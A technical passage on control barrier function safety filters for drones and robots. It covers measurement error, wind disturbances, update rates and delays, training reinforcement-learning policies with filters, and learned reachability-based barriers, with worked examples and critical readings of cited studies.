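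Measuring each obstacle's speed would allow a smaller margin, but the software would have to work out which readings in successive scans belong to the same object. A matching error can produce a large false speed, as the jump of the single circle did. The drone also has to see farther when an obstacle is approaching. If the drone flies at 7 metres per second and the obstacle approaches at 2 metres per second, the required range rises from 5.46 to 8.42 metres, which is beyond the forest drone's 7-metre limit.

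### Building measurement error into the barrier

When a system can state how wrong its measurements might be, the filter can enforce the barrier condition for every state consistent with them. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, derive a condition that is sufficient for this:

∇h·f + ∇h·g u − ε(a + b‖u‖) ≥ −α(h)

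The filter evaluates everything at the estimated state, and ε is the largest possible error in that estimate given the current measurement. The constants a and b measure how quickly the terms of the ordinary condition can change with the state. The extra term makes the filter more cautious, especially for large commands, which do more harm if they point in the wrong direction. Because the extra term contains the length of u, the problem is no longer a quadratic program, but standard solvers can still handle it.

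Suppose a drone controlled by velocity commands is 5 metres from the centre of an obstacle and must stay at least 2 metres from that centre. Its distance to the border of the clearance zone, h, is then 3 metres. With α = 1, the ordinary filter lets it approach at up to 3 metres per second. If its position estimate can be wrong by 0.2 metres, the limit falls to about 2.5 metres per second, with a = 1 and b = ½. The filter then stops any approach 0.2 metres before the border.

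With a measurement error of 2 metres, no command satisfies the condition once the estimated clearance is below 2 metres. The drone may be on either side of the obstacle, so no direction is certain to lead away from it. Measurement error can therefore leave the filter without a permitted command even if the drone has no limits on its motion.

Dean and colleagues tested the method on a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that has to balance. A program trained on 800 labelled images from a fixed virtual camera estimated the Segway's position and tilt. The ordinary filter let the Segway leave the safe set, while the robust filter, which assumed an estimation error of at most ε = 0.2, kept it inside. The largest error in the robust run was 0.201, slightly above the assumed bound even in this controlled setting.

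For errors in a learned estimate, the group uses a bound of this form:

error ≤ Lγ + σ/√n

Here n is the number of training examples recorded within a distance γ of the vehicle's current state, and L and σ are constants that depend on the problem and the learning method. Halving the second term takes four times as many examples. If there are no examples within that distance, the bound is infinite and the filter can guarantee nothing. An engineer can use the bound to decide where to collect more data.

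Examples from an earlier site would count as evidence only if the same view still corresponded to the same state. Different walls, lighting or weather can break that correspondence. Dean and colleagues also note that machine-learning analyses usually concern the average error, whereas the safety proof depends on the worst-case error. A bound on position error does not apply to an obstacle that the system has failed to detect.

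A survey of the site gives the filter a map whose error an engineer can measure, like the reconstruction that Tscholl and colleagues made of their test room. The survey has to come before the first filtered flight, and it does not account for anything that people move afterwards.

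## Wind, model error, delay and the time between commands

A filter with a perfect map can still predict the drone's motion incorrectly. Wind pushes the drone off course, and an extra load or a worn propeller changes how it responds to commands. The filter also works from a slightly old measurement, and the drone follows each command until the next one arrives.

### Two ways to allow for wind

Suppose a drone commands its velocity near a flat wall, and wind can push it towards the wall at up to W metres per second. Let h = x be the drone's distance in metres from the border of the wall's clearance zone, u the commanded speed away from the wall, and w the unknown speed that the wind adds, so x' = u + w. The barrier proof requires u + w ≥ −αx, but the filter has no value for w.

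A *robust* barrier condition assumes the worst wind at every moment:

u ≥ −αx + W

The drone then satisfies the original condition in any wind up to W, so the original proof applies. For a general h and a disturbance that adds to the command, the extra term is W times the length of ∇h·g.

The alternative is to keep the ordinary condition and calculate how far the wind can push the drone over the border. The drone's actual motion satisfies x' ≥ −αx − W, so x never falls below −W/α if it starts above that value. The drone therefore stays in a set slightly larger than the safe set. This property is called *input-to-state safety*.

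With W = 0.5 and α = 1, the robust filter stops the drone half a metre short of the border in still air. The ordinary filter lets the full wind push it half a metre past the border.

Kolathaya and Ames (2018), in *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions*, developed a method between these two. They were responding partly to earlier work with teams of quadrotors, in which delays had caused collisions. Engineers usually added a buffer in such cases, but had no method for estimating its size. With b for the length of ∇h·g and ε for a positive constant that the designer chooses, the method tightens the barrier condition by εb². A disturbance of size W can then do no worse than

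h' ≥ −αh + εb² − bW = −αh + ε(b − W/(2ε))² − W²/(4ε)

The squared term is never negative, so h stays above −W²/(4εα) if it starts there. For the drone near the wall, b = 1. With α = 1 and a wind of 0.5 metres per second towards the wall, the results are:

| ε | Closest approach in still air (m) | Closest approach in the wind (m) | Guaranteed limit (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
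| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.125 |

The limit in the top row is −W/α, since the formula with ε does not apply there. The engineer needs W only to calculate the limit, not to run the filter. The limit gets worse gradually as the wind strengthens.

The extra term matters most when a disturbance has a larger effect in some states than in others. Kolathaya and Ames give the example x' = −x + x²u, where u is the command and x must not exceed 2. A command of zero is safe without a disturbance, but adding a constant 1 to the command drives x from 2 towards infinity. With the extra term, x stays below 2 + d²/4 for a disturbance of size d. This limit can be very loose. For a constant disturbance of 5, it is 8.25, although x would settle at about 2.13.

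### A multicopter in front of a fan

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Filter for Multicopter Collision-Free Tracking under disturbances*, Qi, Yang and Xia (2024) used this method to filter learned policies. Their barrier is the highest speed from which the drone could still brake in time, minus its actual speed of approach. The extra term adds an acceleration of up to 1 metre per second squared, intended to push the drone away from nearby obstacles.

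In simulation, the drone followed a figure-eight at up to about 0.36 metres per second among three spheres with a 10-centimetre radius. Random disturbances of up to 1 metre per second squared acted along each axis. Over 20 tests, an unfiltered policy trained with a collision penalty averaged 7 collisions with disturbances and 2 without. The filtered policies had none, but only "when outliers are excluded". A safety guarantee must also cover outliers, so this result does not support the group's claim of rigorously guaranteed safety.

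The theorem is also weaker than that claim. It assumes that the quadratic program always has a solution, and its proof shows only that the drone stays in the enlarged set. The border was 15 centimetres from each sphere's centre, or 5 from its surface, while the group's Crazyflie measures about 6 centimetres from its centre to its propeller tips. A drone whose centre is on the border could therefore touch the sphere.

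A real Crazyflie then completed the figure-eight without a collision, including with a fan blowing. The paper gives neither the wind speed nor the number of flights. The group also did not test a barrier filter without the extra term, so it is unclear how much that term helped.

### Estimating the disturbance during flight

An engineer can measure a bound on the disturbance before designing the filter. Sinhmar, Greiff and Di Cairano (2024), in *Practical and Safe Navigation Function Based Motion Planning of UAVs*, flew a Crazyflie to a series of target positions and fitted a simple model of its motion. The drone's acceleration never differed from the model's prediction by more than 1.0 metre per second squared. Their method adjusts the drone's target position instead of filtering its commands, but it also depends on such a bound. The measurement covers one drone under the conditions of those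 flights, and the disturbance at a windier site could be larger. *Escape-Aware Control Barrier Functions for Quadrotor Safety under Body-Rate Limits* (2026) instead assumes that gusts in its simulations add at most 1.5 metres per second squared.

A *disturbance observer* estimates the disturbance during flight, so the filter needs a margin only for the error in that estimate. It compares the drone's measured motion with the model's prediction and attributes the difference to the disturbance. For the drone near the wall, the estimate ŵ follows

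ŵ' = λ(w − ŵ)

where λ is the observer's gain. If the wind speed changes by at most R metres per second each second, the error e = w − ŵ satisfies

|e(t)| ≤ |e(0)|e^(−λt) + R/λ

With R = 0.5 and λ = 5 per second, the error settles at or below 0.1 metres per second, so the filter can use a margin of 0.1 instead of 0.5.

This bound fails in a sudden gust because the wind changes faster than R. If the wind jumps by 2 metres per second, the estimate is initially wrong by the same amount, and the drone drifts about 40 centimetres before the observer corrects the estimate. A higher gain reduces this drift but makes the estimate more sensitive to sensor noise.

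*Safe Learning-Based Adaptive Augmentation Control for Fixed-Wing UAV under Uncertainty* (2026) adds an observer to a barrier filter for a simulated aeroplane. Raguse, Kracke and colleagues prove the same kind of bound, which is the maximum rate of change of the disturbance divided by the smallest observer gain. They also assume that the disturbance acts only in directions that the control surfaces can counter.

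Their filter limits the aircraft's rotation rates and keeps roll and pitch within 30 degrees. In the simulated flight, the aircraft changed course by 100 degrees and back, climbed 250 metres and accelerated from 30 to 40 metres per second. A conventional controller without a filter exceeded the roll limit. The combined system stayed within the limits, and the filter intervened at about 35 and 65 seconds. A single simulated flight gives little evidence of how often the system would fail.

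The proof also assumes a limit on how fast the disturbance changes, which the filter itself could violate. The disturbance in this study includes errors in how strongly the control surfaces act, so it changes whenever they move. An abrupt correction by the filter could make it change faster than the proof allows.

*Adaptive control* estimates the model's parameters, such as the strength of the control surfaces, and adjusts them until the aircraft responds as intended. According to Raguse and colleagues, the guarantees of this method typically require parameters that are constant or change slowly. They replaced the usual adjustment rule with a learned policy that sets how fast 12 parameters change.

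An adaptive controller can treat the filter's corrections as a disturbance and act to cancel them. In the group's simulation, this drove the estimated parameters to their limits. The group prevented it by including each correction in the motion the controller predicts.

Other projects make similar assumptions or need a lot of flight data. Elbalshy (2025), in *Control Barrier Function Approach for Safe Uavs Navigation and Control*, uses an observer to adjust a quadrotor's safety margin and claims, based on simulations, that the method is robust to slowly changing disturbances. In *Neural Barriers* (2026), a Crazyflie flew with a learned model of the disturbance in fan-generated wind of 7.62 metres per second. The model was trained on two 150-second flights beforehand and, during flight, on up to the last 60 seconds of data. A model fitted to the past minute may lag behind wind that changes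 within seconds.

### Limiting the total disturbance

A robust filter is designed as if the strongest possible gust could last forever. The filter in *LEAP-CBF* (So, Yu and Fan, 2026) instead assumes a limit on the total disturbance over time, so it can tolerate gusts that are strong but brief.

The method assigns each state a value J, the smallest total disturbance that would cause a failure if the vehicle followed a fixed fallback policy. Suppose the fallback for the drone near the wall is to hover, and the total is wind speed multiplied by time. If the drone is x metres from the border, the wind has to carry it x metres to cause a failure, so J = x. A gust of 5 metres per second that lasts a tenth of a second adds only half a metre to the total. With a disturbance budget of 1 metre, the filter switches to the fallback 1 metre from the border. With α = 1, a robust filter designed for a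 constant wind of 5 metres per second would keep the drone 5 metres away.

The guarantee holds because the vehicle follows the fallback whenever J is at or below the budget, so disturbances could cause a failure only by using up the whole budget after J last fell to that level. But a steady wind of 0.5 metres per second uses up 1 metre of the budget in two seconds, so the guarantee suits brief gusts better than constant wind.

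So and colleagues ran 200 simulations for each setting of each filter. In one task, a robot with a top speed of 0.6 metres per second had to cross a crowd of five agents moving at 0.9 metres per second. An adversary briefly pushed nearby agents towards the robot. A filter with a fixed limit on the disturbance at each moment was not robust enough when the limit was small, and made too little progress when it was large. LEAP-CBF gave a better combination of safety and completed crossings than the fixed-limit filter did at any limit tested.

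In another task, six simulated vehicles swapped places while their accelerations lagged behind their commands. LEAP-CBF performed best as the lag increased, although training included no lag. The filter with a fixed limit was competitive at moderate lag, but its performance dropped sharply at higher lag.

In the hardware test, LEAP-CBF steered a four-legged robot away from a Crazyflie that turned towards it at random. It performed better than the other filters, but the test shows little about a drone in wind. The guarantee also applies only to the exact value of J, which the group approximates with reinforcement learning that may not converge to it.

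### Commands held between updates

The barrier proof requires the filter to correct the command continuously, but a flight computer holds each command for T seconds. Suppose the drone near the wall flies towards the border as fast as the ordinary condition allows, so its command is −kx, with k in place of α. If the drone holds this command for T seconds, its distance changes from x to

x − kxT = (1 − kT)x

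At 10 updates per second, T = 0.1 seconds. With k = 5, the drone covers half the remaining distance to the border in each step. With k = 12, each step multiplies the distance by −0.2, so a drone 5 metres from the border is 1 metre past it one step later, even though the command satisfied the barrier condition when the filter calculated it.

The drone then overshoots in alternate directions, from −1 metre to 0.2 metres and then to −0.04 metres, which is a form of chattering. If k is above 20, each overshoot is larger than the last. The drone avoids crossing the border only if k is at most 1/T.

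Chattering can also come from a filter's switching rule. The basic version of LEAP-CBF chatters near its threshold because it alternates between the policy and the fallback. To smooth this, So and colleagues add a quadratic program that intervenes before the threshold, but the filter still switches to the fallback when J reaches the threshold. Another version avoids switching but must track how much disturbance has already occurred.

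A designer can also write the barrier condition directly for the updates. *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays* (2025) requires the next value of h to be at least (1 − λ) times the current one. Here λ is a number between 0 and 1, and in the example it is kT. This keeps h from being negative at the updates, but not necessarily between them. At 9 metres per second and 10 updates per second, a drone's path could run straight through a post, from 45 centimetres in front of it at one update to 45 centimetres behind it at the next.

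Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, derive conditions that cover the whole interval. With h positive in the safe set, their best one is

h' ≥ −(γ/T)h + ½Tη

where γ is above 0 and at most 1, and η limits how fast h' can fall while the command stays constant. After τ seconds, h is at least h + h'τ − ½ητ². Substituting the condition gives

(1 − γτ/T)h + ½ητ(T − τ)

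Neither term is negative for any τ up to T, so the drone stays safe throughout the interval.

As a result, the drone may be unable to enter a strip of width ηT²/(2γ) inside the border. If η is 5 metres per second squared and γ is 1, the strip is 2.5 centimetres wide at 10 updates per second and 1 millimetre wide at 50.

Breeden and colleagues compared this condition with cruder ones for a simulated wheeled vehicle that had to pass an obstacle 10 units in radius. These are the smallest strip widths that each method could achieve, in the same units:

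| Time between updates (s) | Earlier method | Improved version of it | Condition above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2 × 10⁴² | 0.54 | 0.013 |
| 0.01 | 420 | 0.054 | 0.00013 |
| 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.0054 | 0.0000013 |

At 0.1 seconds, the earlier method made the vehicle turn away from its target. When the group added a corridor 0.3 units wide, the vehicle got through under the condition above but stopped under the others. All these methods guarantee safety in theory, so a vehicle may stop only because its margin is badly estimated. The group also proves that a permitted command always exists if updates are frequent enough and the vehicle can always satisfy the continuous condition with some room to spare.

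*Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024) checks the predicted state at the next update and adds a margin for the time in between. A backup manoeuvre must also account for the time between updates, and *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (2020) does this by simulating the manoeuvre with each command held constant until the next update.

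### Acting on old information

Delay is a separate problem from slow updates, because the drone acts on an old state even if commands arrive continuously. Sensing, computing, radio transmission and the motors all add delay. Sinhmar and colleagues' program took about 3 to 5 milliseconds to solve its optimisation problems, and its computing time grew in proportion to the number of obstacles. A site with more obstacles can therefore lengthen the delay and also leave the drone less space to move safely before it responds.

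With a delay of τ seconds, the drone near the wall follows

x'(t) = −kx(t − τ)

With a delay τ, the drone overshoots the border if kτ is greater than 1/e, or about 0.37. For the delay of about 80 milliseconds in the FastBridge flights, k can be at most 4.6 per second without overshooting. Rahmadiansah's simulated drone came within a millimetre of its limit, which leaves almost no room for such a delay.

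Delay also makes wind harder to handle, because it limits how large k can be. A wind of speed W can push the drone up to W/k past the border, so a larger k would reduce the error. With k capped at 4.6, a wind of 0.5 metres per second can still push the drone 11 centimetres past the border.

A filter can compensate for delay by predicting where the drone will be when the command takes effect. *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (2026) explains that checking the current state is not enough, because the filter cannot recall commands already sent, which will still move the drone. For the drone near the wall, the filter adds the movement from those commands to the measured position. An unknown wind of 0.5 metres per second would make that prediction wrong by 4 centimetres after 80 milliseconds.

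Prediction and larger margins do not always help. *Where Delay Compensation Belongs in a Decentralized Mean-Field-Game Swarm* (2026) simulates drones that take turns broadcasting their positions on a shared radio channel. The resulting delay did not disrupt route planning, which uses only the crowd's average position, but it caused the barrier filter that keeps individual drones apart to fail. A constant wider margin made collisions more frequent in a bottleneck. Predicting each neighbour's current position helped only when broadcasts were too infrequent for the filter to work without prediction. With more frequent broadcasts, prediction errors caused additional collisions.

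### A margin too wide to fly with

Put the drone between two parallel walls whose clearance borders are L metres apart. The robust filter requires it to be able to resist a wind of speed W towards either wall. Combining the two conditions shows that a permitted command exists only if

L ≥ 2W/α

With α = 2 per second and a bound of 0.5 metres per second, the filter allows the drone through passages as narrow as half a metre. If the engineer raises the bound to 3 metres per second to cover an unfamiliar site, the filter permits no command in a passage 2 metres wide, even on a calm day. In the open, it keeps the drone at least 1.5 metres from every border in still air, so the drone can never reach a goal closer to a border than that.

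A smaller bound on the wind would let the drone through, but the guarantee would no longer hold once the wind exceeded that bound. Raising α would also help, up to the limits set by delay, update rate and braking power.

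## Training with the filter, and training the filter itself

In the two 2026 transfer studies, the filter was added only after the policy had been trained, and the barrier function was a hand-written formula. The policy can instead train with the filter in place, so that it learns to allow for the filter's corrections. A neural network can also replace the formula, which helps when nobody knows a formula that respects the drone's limits.

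### What a late filter does to a trained policy

A filter changes where the drone goes and how fast, so a policy trained without one ends up in situations it rarely met in training. Suppose a policy has learned to pass obstacles at 6 metres per second with a small, last-moment swerve. In the earlier example, with an obstacle centred 5 metres ahead, the filter cuts the forward speed to 2.1 metres per second. The policy must then steer a slow drone near an obstacle, although in training the drone was always fast at that distance. The filter still prevents a collision, but the policy may steer badly.

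Filter corrections cause an additional problem for policies that receive their own previous action, such as the Crazyflie controller that reads its last 32 observations. In training, the proposed command and the executed command were always the same. After a correction they differ, and the flight software has to report one of them to the policy. The proposed command doesn't explain how the drone moved, and the executed command is one the policy would not have chosen, so either way the observation is unlike those in training.

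*Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) measured how much worse a policy performs when its filter is added only after training, using a simulated Crazyflie. The filter predicts the drone's motion over the next 20 control steps and changes a command if no safe continuation exists. It does not use a barrier function. The policy had to fly a figure-eight in five seconds, and a perfect flight would score 250 points. The position limits were 5 per cent tighter than the figure-eight, so a drone that obeyed them had to cut off the figure's outer edges.

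A policy trained without the filter averaged 222.1 points flying alone and 200.2 with the filter. Some of this loss was unavoidable, because the limits rule out a perfect flight. The rest came from the mismatch between policy and filter. A policy that doesn't account for the filter can keep pushing against a limit while the filter keeps stopping it, which makes the commands jerky.

### Training with the filter switched on

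Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues then changed the training in three ways. They passed every training command through the filter. They started each episode in a state from which the filter could find a safe continuation. And they deducted a penalty for each correction:

penalty = w‖u_nom − u‖²

where u_nom is the policy's proposal, u is the command that the filter returns, and w is a weight. They trained each version five times and tested it from 100 starting points. These are the average scores:

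| Training | Score with filter | Score without filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| No filter, 0.1 points deducted per violation | 210.3 | 222.2 |
| With filter, w = 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| With filter, w = 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| With filter, w = 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

Training with the filter recovered about 14 of the 22 points lost by adding the filter late. However, simply penalizing the policy for breaking a limit, with no filter in training, recovered 10. The 4-point difference is small compared with the scores' standard deviation of about 14.

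The benefits during training were clearer. Without the filter or a deduction, the simulated drone was outside its limits at 83 per cent of training steps, compared with 0.2 per cent with the filter, and it needed 2.5 times as many steps to reach a score of 200. But each step with the filter took about five times as long to compute, so filtered training in a simulator would take about twice as long to reach that score. Fewer steps and fewer violations matter most when the policy trains on a real drone, where a violation can mean a crash.

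The group also flew each policy, trained in simulation, five times around a flat figure-eight on a real Crazyflie. Out of a possible 375 points, the policy trained without a filter or deduction scored 263.5, the one trained with a deduction for violations scored 311.7, and the one trained with the filter and w = 1 scored 316.1. The filter in these flights allowed for a model error of up to 0.0515. The group had measured errors as large as 0.1267 but left out the largest as outliers, so the filter's guarantee did not cover every disturbance they had seen.

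### Why a filtered policy comes to rely on the filter

The policy trained with w = 1 scored 214.1 with the filter but 31.2 without it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) analyses a cause of this kind of dependence, which it calls *action aliasing*. A filter that returns the nearest safe command replaces many proposed commands with the same safe one, so they all earn the same reward.

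In the example with the 2.1 limit, the drone flies at 2.1 whether the policy proposes a forward speed of 2.1, 6 or 60. Training therefore doesn't push the policy toward any one of these speeds over the others. If the engineer later removes the filter, the drone flies at whatever speed the policy proposes.

The penalty on corrections removes this indifference. It is 15w for a proposal of 6 and about 3,350w for a proposal of 60, so training pushes the proposal back towards 2.1. But the penalty also changes the policy's objective. When w is very large, a policy can get more reward by staying far from the limits than by doing its task well, which may be why the score in the table falls to 202.4 at w = 100.

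An engineer can treat the filter as part of the environment or as the last layer of the policy. In the first case, training uses only the results of the filter's corrections. In the second, training calculates how each correction depends on the command the policy proposed. Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable result is the same for both approaches, under assumptions that include a convex set of safe commands. For some algorithms that sample actions from a learned distribution, the individual training updates are also identical.

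The two arrangements differ for policies that always return the same command in the same state. Such a policy often learns from a *critic*, a second network that estimates the future reward of each command. When the filter is part of the environment, an accurate critic gives the same estimate for every forward speed above 2.1, so its slope with respect to forward speed is zero in that range. An inaccurate critic may still have some slope there and, by accident, help the policy learn.

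When the filter is part of the policy, the zero gradient comes from the filter itself. In the example, the filter outputs (2.1, u₂) for every proposed forward speed above 2.1, where u₂ is the proposed sideways speed. Changing the forward proposal within that range does not change the output, so training can improve the sideways speed but receives no signal about the forward speed. If a second constraint also fixes the sideways speed, training receives no signal at all.

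*Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates exactly how the reward depends on the executed command, including through the next state, and multiplies the result by the filter's sensitivity to the proposed command. Where that sensitivity is zero, the product is zero even with accurate knowledge of the drone's motion.

Markgraf and colleagues found in experiments that action aliasing did more harm when the filter was part of the policy than when it was part of the environment. With suitable penalties, though, including the filter in the policy worked as well or better in a range of environments. An engineer who wants a simple solution can leave the filter in the environment, which requires no change to the learning algorithm.

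### Whether joint training ties a policy to its environment

Naeem and Haque object that training with a filter ties the policy to one environment and typically requires retraining when the scenario changes. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues instead measured the policy's dependence on the filter. A drone that keeps its filter at the new site still has what the policy depends on, unless the filter has to behave differently there, for example because stronger winds require a wider margin.

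Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, separated the effects of the filter and the reward. Their simulated vehicle was a point that commands its velocity in a square arena, with the start, goal and obstacles placed at random. They trained policies with a barrier filter, with a reward that penalises unsafe proposals, with both, and with neither. The filter used the closed formula for a single constraint, so it could run in 4,096 simulations at once without a numerical solver. Each policy then faced 1,000 random arenas, with these success rates in per cent:

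| Training | With filter in the test | Without filter in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | not reported | 51.4 |
| Safety reward | not reported | 91.9 |
| Filter | 98.8 | 38.7 |
| Filter and safety reward | 99.0 | 92.7 |

When flown without the filter, the policy trained only with the filter succeeded in 38.7 per cent of arenas, compared with 51.4 per cent for the ordinary policy. Adding the safety reward to its training raised this to 92.7 per cent, but a policy trained with the safety reward and no filter reached 91.9 per cent. The difference is eight arenas in 1,000, which could easily be chance. When the simulated motion included random errors, the gap widened to about 4 points, with 91.7 per cent for the policy trained with both and 87.6 per cent for the one trained with the reward alone.

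So most of the safety that these policies kept when flying without the filter came from the reward rather than the filter. Yang and colleagues argue that a policy trained with both the reward and the filter can work without a filter. But that policy still failed in 73 of 1,000 arenas and has no barrier proof, so the result doesn't justify removing the filter from a drone.

The blank cells in the table are the most relevant to Naeem and Haque's method, which trains a policy without a filter and adds one later. Without those results, the experiment cannot show how much worse a policy performs when the filter is added only after training.

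Yang and colleagues also trained a humanoid robot with a filter in simulation. The real robot then walked around obstacles and climbed stairs, including stairs 30 centimetres high, without a filter or further training. This counts against a strong version of Naeem and Haque's objection, because a policy trained with a filter worked in a new environment. But it is weak evidence about drones, and the paper gives no success counts for the real robot.

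None of these experiments moved a jointly trained policy to much denser surroundings. Yang and colleagues randomised the arenas in both training and testing, and Naeem and Haque did not include a jointly trained policy in their comparison. A direct test would be to train one policy with the filter and one without in Naeem and Haque's sparse field, then fly both behind the same filter in the crowded field. The difference might be small, because the filter would rarely intervene in the sparse field, leaving the policy few corrections to learn from.

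### Training a network to be a barrier

A hand-written barrier function often ignores the drone's physical limits. Suppose a drone can accelerate or brake at no more than 1 metre per second squared and is flying at 2 metres per second towards a wall 1 metre away. Its clearance is positive, but it needs 2 metres to stop, so a valid barrier function must be negative in this state. For a flat wall, the stopping distance gives a suitable formula, but among irregular obstacles there may be no simple one.

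A neural network can represent the function instead. Call its output ĥ, and let m be the best value that the barrier condition can reach with an allowed command u:

m(x) = max over u of [∇ĥ·f + ∇ĥ·g u] + αĥ

If m is zero or positive, some allowed command satisfies the condition. A typical training loss averages three penalties over many sampled states:

- max(0, ε − ĥ) at states labelled safe, which pushes ĥ above a small margin ε;
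- max(0, ε + ĥ) at states labelled unsafe, which pushes ĥ below −ε;
- max(0, ε − m) at states near or inside the safe set, which pushes the network towards a function that the drone can obey.

The labels are hard to choose. If the engineer labels every state outside an obstacle as safe, that includes the drone 1 metre from the wall, and the first penalty conflicts with the third.

Researchers can also train a single function both to keep the drone out of unsafe states and to bring it to the goal. A *Lyapunov-barrier function* W is zero at the goal, at most some constant c at safe states, and greater than c at unsafe ones. Wherever W is at most c, except at the goal, some allowed command makes it fall. A drone that started in a safe state and always used such a command would never reach an unsafe state, because W would have to rise above c. If W also fell fast enough, the drone would reach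 the goal.

This removes the conflict between two separate conditions, but not the topological limit on smooth control laws. Somewhere around a round obstacle in open space, a smooth W has zero slope, and no velocity command can decrease W there. Training can shrink the area where the condition fails until hardly any samples land in it. The average loss then approaches zero, although the drone can still get stuck.

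### Why a low loss is not a proof

The barrier theorem requires m to be zero or positive at every state the drone can reach, but training checks m only at sampled states. If 10,000 random samples contain no violation, an engineer can be 95 per cent confident that violations fill less than about 0.03 per cent of the sampled region. However, the drone does not visit states at random in flight, and a policy that pushes towards its goal can hold it at the border of the safe set, where an error in ĥ matters most.

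Verification extends the check from the sampled states to the states between them. Suppose m changes by at most L per unit of distance between states, and every state lies within distance r of a checked one. If m is at least Lr at every checked state, it cannot be negative anywhere.

For a drone at fixed height, with two position coordinates between −3 and 3 metres and two velocity components between −2 and 2 metres per second, a grid with a spacing of 0.1 has 5.76 million cells. No state is more than 0.1 from the centre of its cell, so with L = 5 the computer has to check that m ≥ 0.5 at every centre, which is manageable. A full quadrotor model has 12 or more state variables, and dividing each into 40 intervals would make about 1.7 × 10¹⁹ cells. At a billion checks a second, the calculation would take more than 500 years.

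Better methods calculate bounds on the network's output over large boxes of states and split only the boxes where the bounds are inconclusive. This avoids most of the work where the condition holds by a wide margin, but near the border of a large safe set it may barely hold. In the wall example, the barrier is x − v²/2, where x is the distance to the wall and v is the speed of approach. On the border, full braking makes the barrier's rate of change exactly zero, so m is also zero and any error in the network can make it negative.

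The engineer can create room for error by designing the barrier for weaker braking than the drone can manage. If the barrier is designed for braking at 0.9 metres per second squared and the drone can manage 1, then m is about 0.22 on the border at 2 metres per second. The safe set becomes smaller, because the barrier now requires 2.22 metres to stop from that speed instead of 2.

### A barrier learned from the best possible evasion

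*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, a dissertation by Bojan Derajić, avoids the labelling problem by calculating the right answers before training. For each state, a solver computes the *Hamilton-Jacobi value*, which is the smallest clearance the drone will have from then on if it uses the best possible commands within its limits. The value is zero or positive exactly where the drone can still avoid a collision according to the model. For the flat wall, it is x − v²/2.

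The calculation is too slow to repeat in flight for every new map. Derajić collected 2,000 maps of a simulated forest and expanded them to 16,000 by rotating and reflecting them. The solver used a grid of 2.56 million states for each map and took about 16 hours in total. A large network then learned to convert a map of distances into the weights of a small network with 3,633 parameters. The filter can evaluate this small network 200 times a second.

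The small network does not learn the barrier from scratch. The filter calculates

ĥ = c − r

where c is the distance to the nearest mapped obstacle and r is the network's output, which can never be negative. For the flat wall, r should equal the stopping distance, v²/2. The subtraction guarantees that ĥ is negative inside every mapped obstacle, however badly the network has learned. It does not guarantee that r is large enough, so the filter may still let the drone fly too fast to stop.

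Derajić tested this structure with a related method for a ground robot among moving obstacles. He compared the predicted safe set with the calculated one by dividing the area they share by the total area they cover together. This ratio was 0.971 to 0.975 with the subtraction and about 0.965 without it. The network without the subtraction also classified some points inside obstacles as safe.

In the same test, he added a term to the loss that grows when the prediction and the true value have opposite signs. If the true value is 0.1, squared error alone penalizes predictions of −0.1 and 0.3 equally, although only −0.1 misclassifies a safe state as unsafe. The extra term raised the overlap from 0.967 to 0.975, which still left about 2.5 per cent of the combined area in only one of the two sets.

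### The unfamiliar forest

Derajić trained the drone's barrier in a forest of cylinders with a radius of 0.5 metres, then tested it in one with radii from 0.2 to 1 metre. Each filter was tested with the obstacle-blind controller described earlier, in 200 scenarios per forest with ten obstacles each. In the unfamiliar forest, the success rate was 90.5 per cent for the learned barrier with the subtraction, 88.5 for the one without it and 45.0 for the hand-tuned barrier. The learned barriers had two and four fewer successful flights than in the familiar forest, which is within the range of chance, while the hand-tuned barrier had 27 fewer. Flights that ran out of time also counted as failures, so the failure rates are not collision rates.

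The learned barriers probably transferred well because they take the current map as an input. When the obstacles change size, the distance c changes with them, and the network only has to correct for speed and braking. The test also changed little besides obstacle size. It used the same drone and still had ten cylindrical obstacles.

The hand-tuned barrier was second-order, with both constants equal to 1 per second. If a drone is flying at 2 metres per second towards a wall that first appears on its map 2.6 metres away, this barrier requires braking at 1.4 metres per second squared, but the drone can brake at only 1. This situation can occur in the test because the map extends 3 metres in each direction and the drone moves 0.4 metres between updates. An exact Hamilton-Jacobi barrier with Derajić's settings would require braking at only 0.79.

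The barrier theorem therefore stops applying to the hand-tuned barrier in an ordinary situation. Full braking would still stop this drone in time, so the example does not by itself explain the collisions.

The comparison does not show that learning was necessary. A hand-written barrier based on stopping distance would also account for the drone's limits, but Derajić did not test one in the forest. The hand-tuned barrier also kept the constants he had chosen in the familiar forest, and retuning them might have recovered some of the performance it lost.

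### What the learned barrier cannot prove

Derajić did not verify that the learned barriers satisfy the barrier condition. His filter also allows slack in that condition so that the filter always returns a command. The barrier theorem would apply only if the learned function were valid, the slack stayed at zero, the motion model and state were exact, and the drone were inside the new safe set after each map update.

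Verifying one barrier would not be enough, because every new map produces a new barrier. The map has 80 × 80 cells, so a proof that covered all maps would have to allow for 6,400 inputs as well as the drone's state. An engineer could instead try to verify each barrier during flight, but in this test a new one arrived every fifth of a second.

The new maps also need a separate argument. The range is 3 metres and the drone travels 0.4 metres between updates, so a newly visible obstacle may be only 2.6 metres away. The drone needs 2 metres to stop from its top speed, which leaves a margin of 0.6 metres. This covers obstacles that enter at the edge of the map, but not one that appears from behind another at close range.

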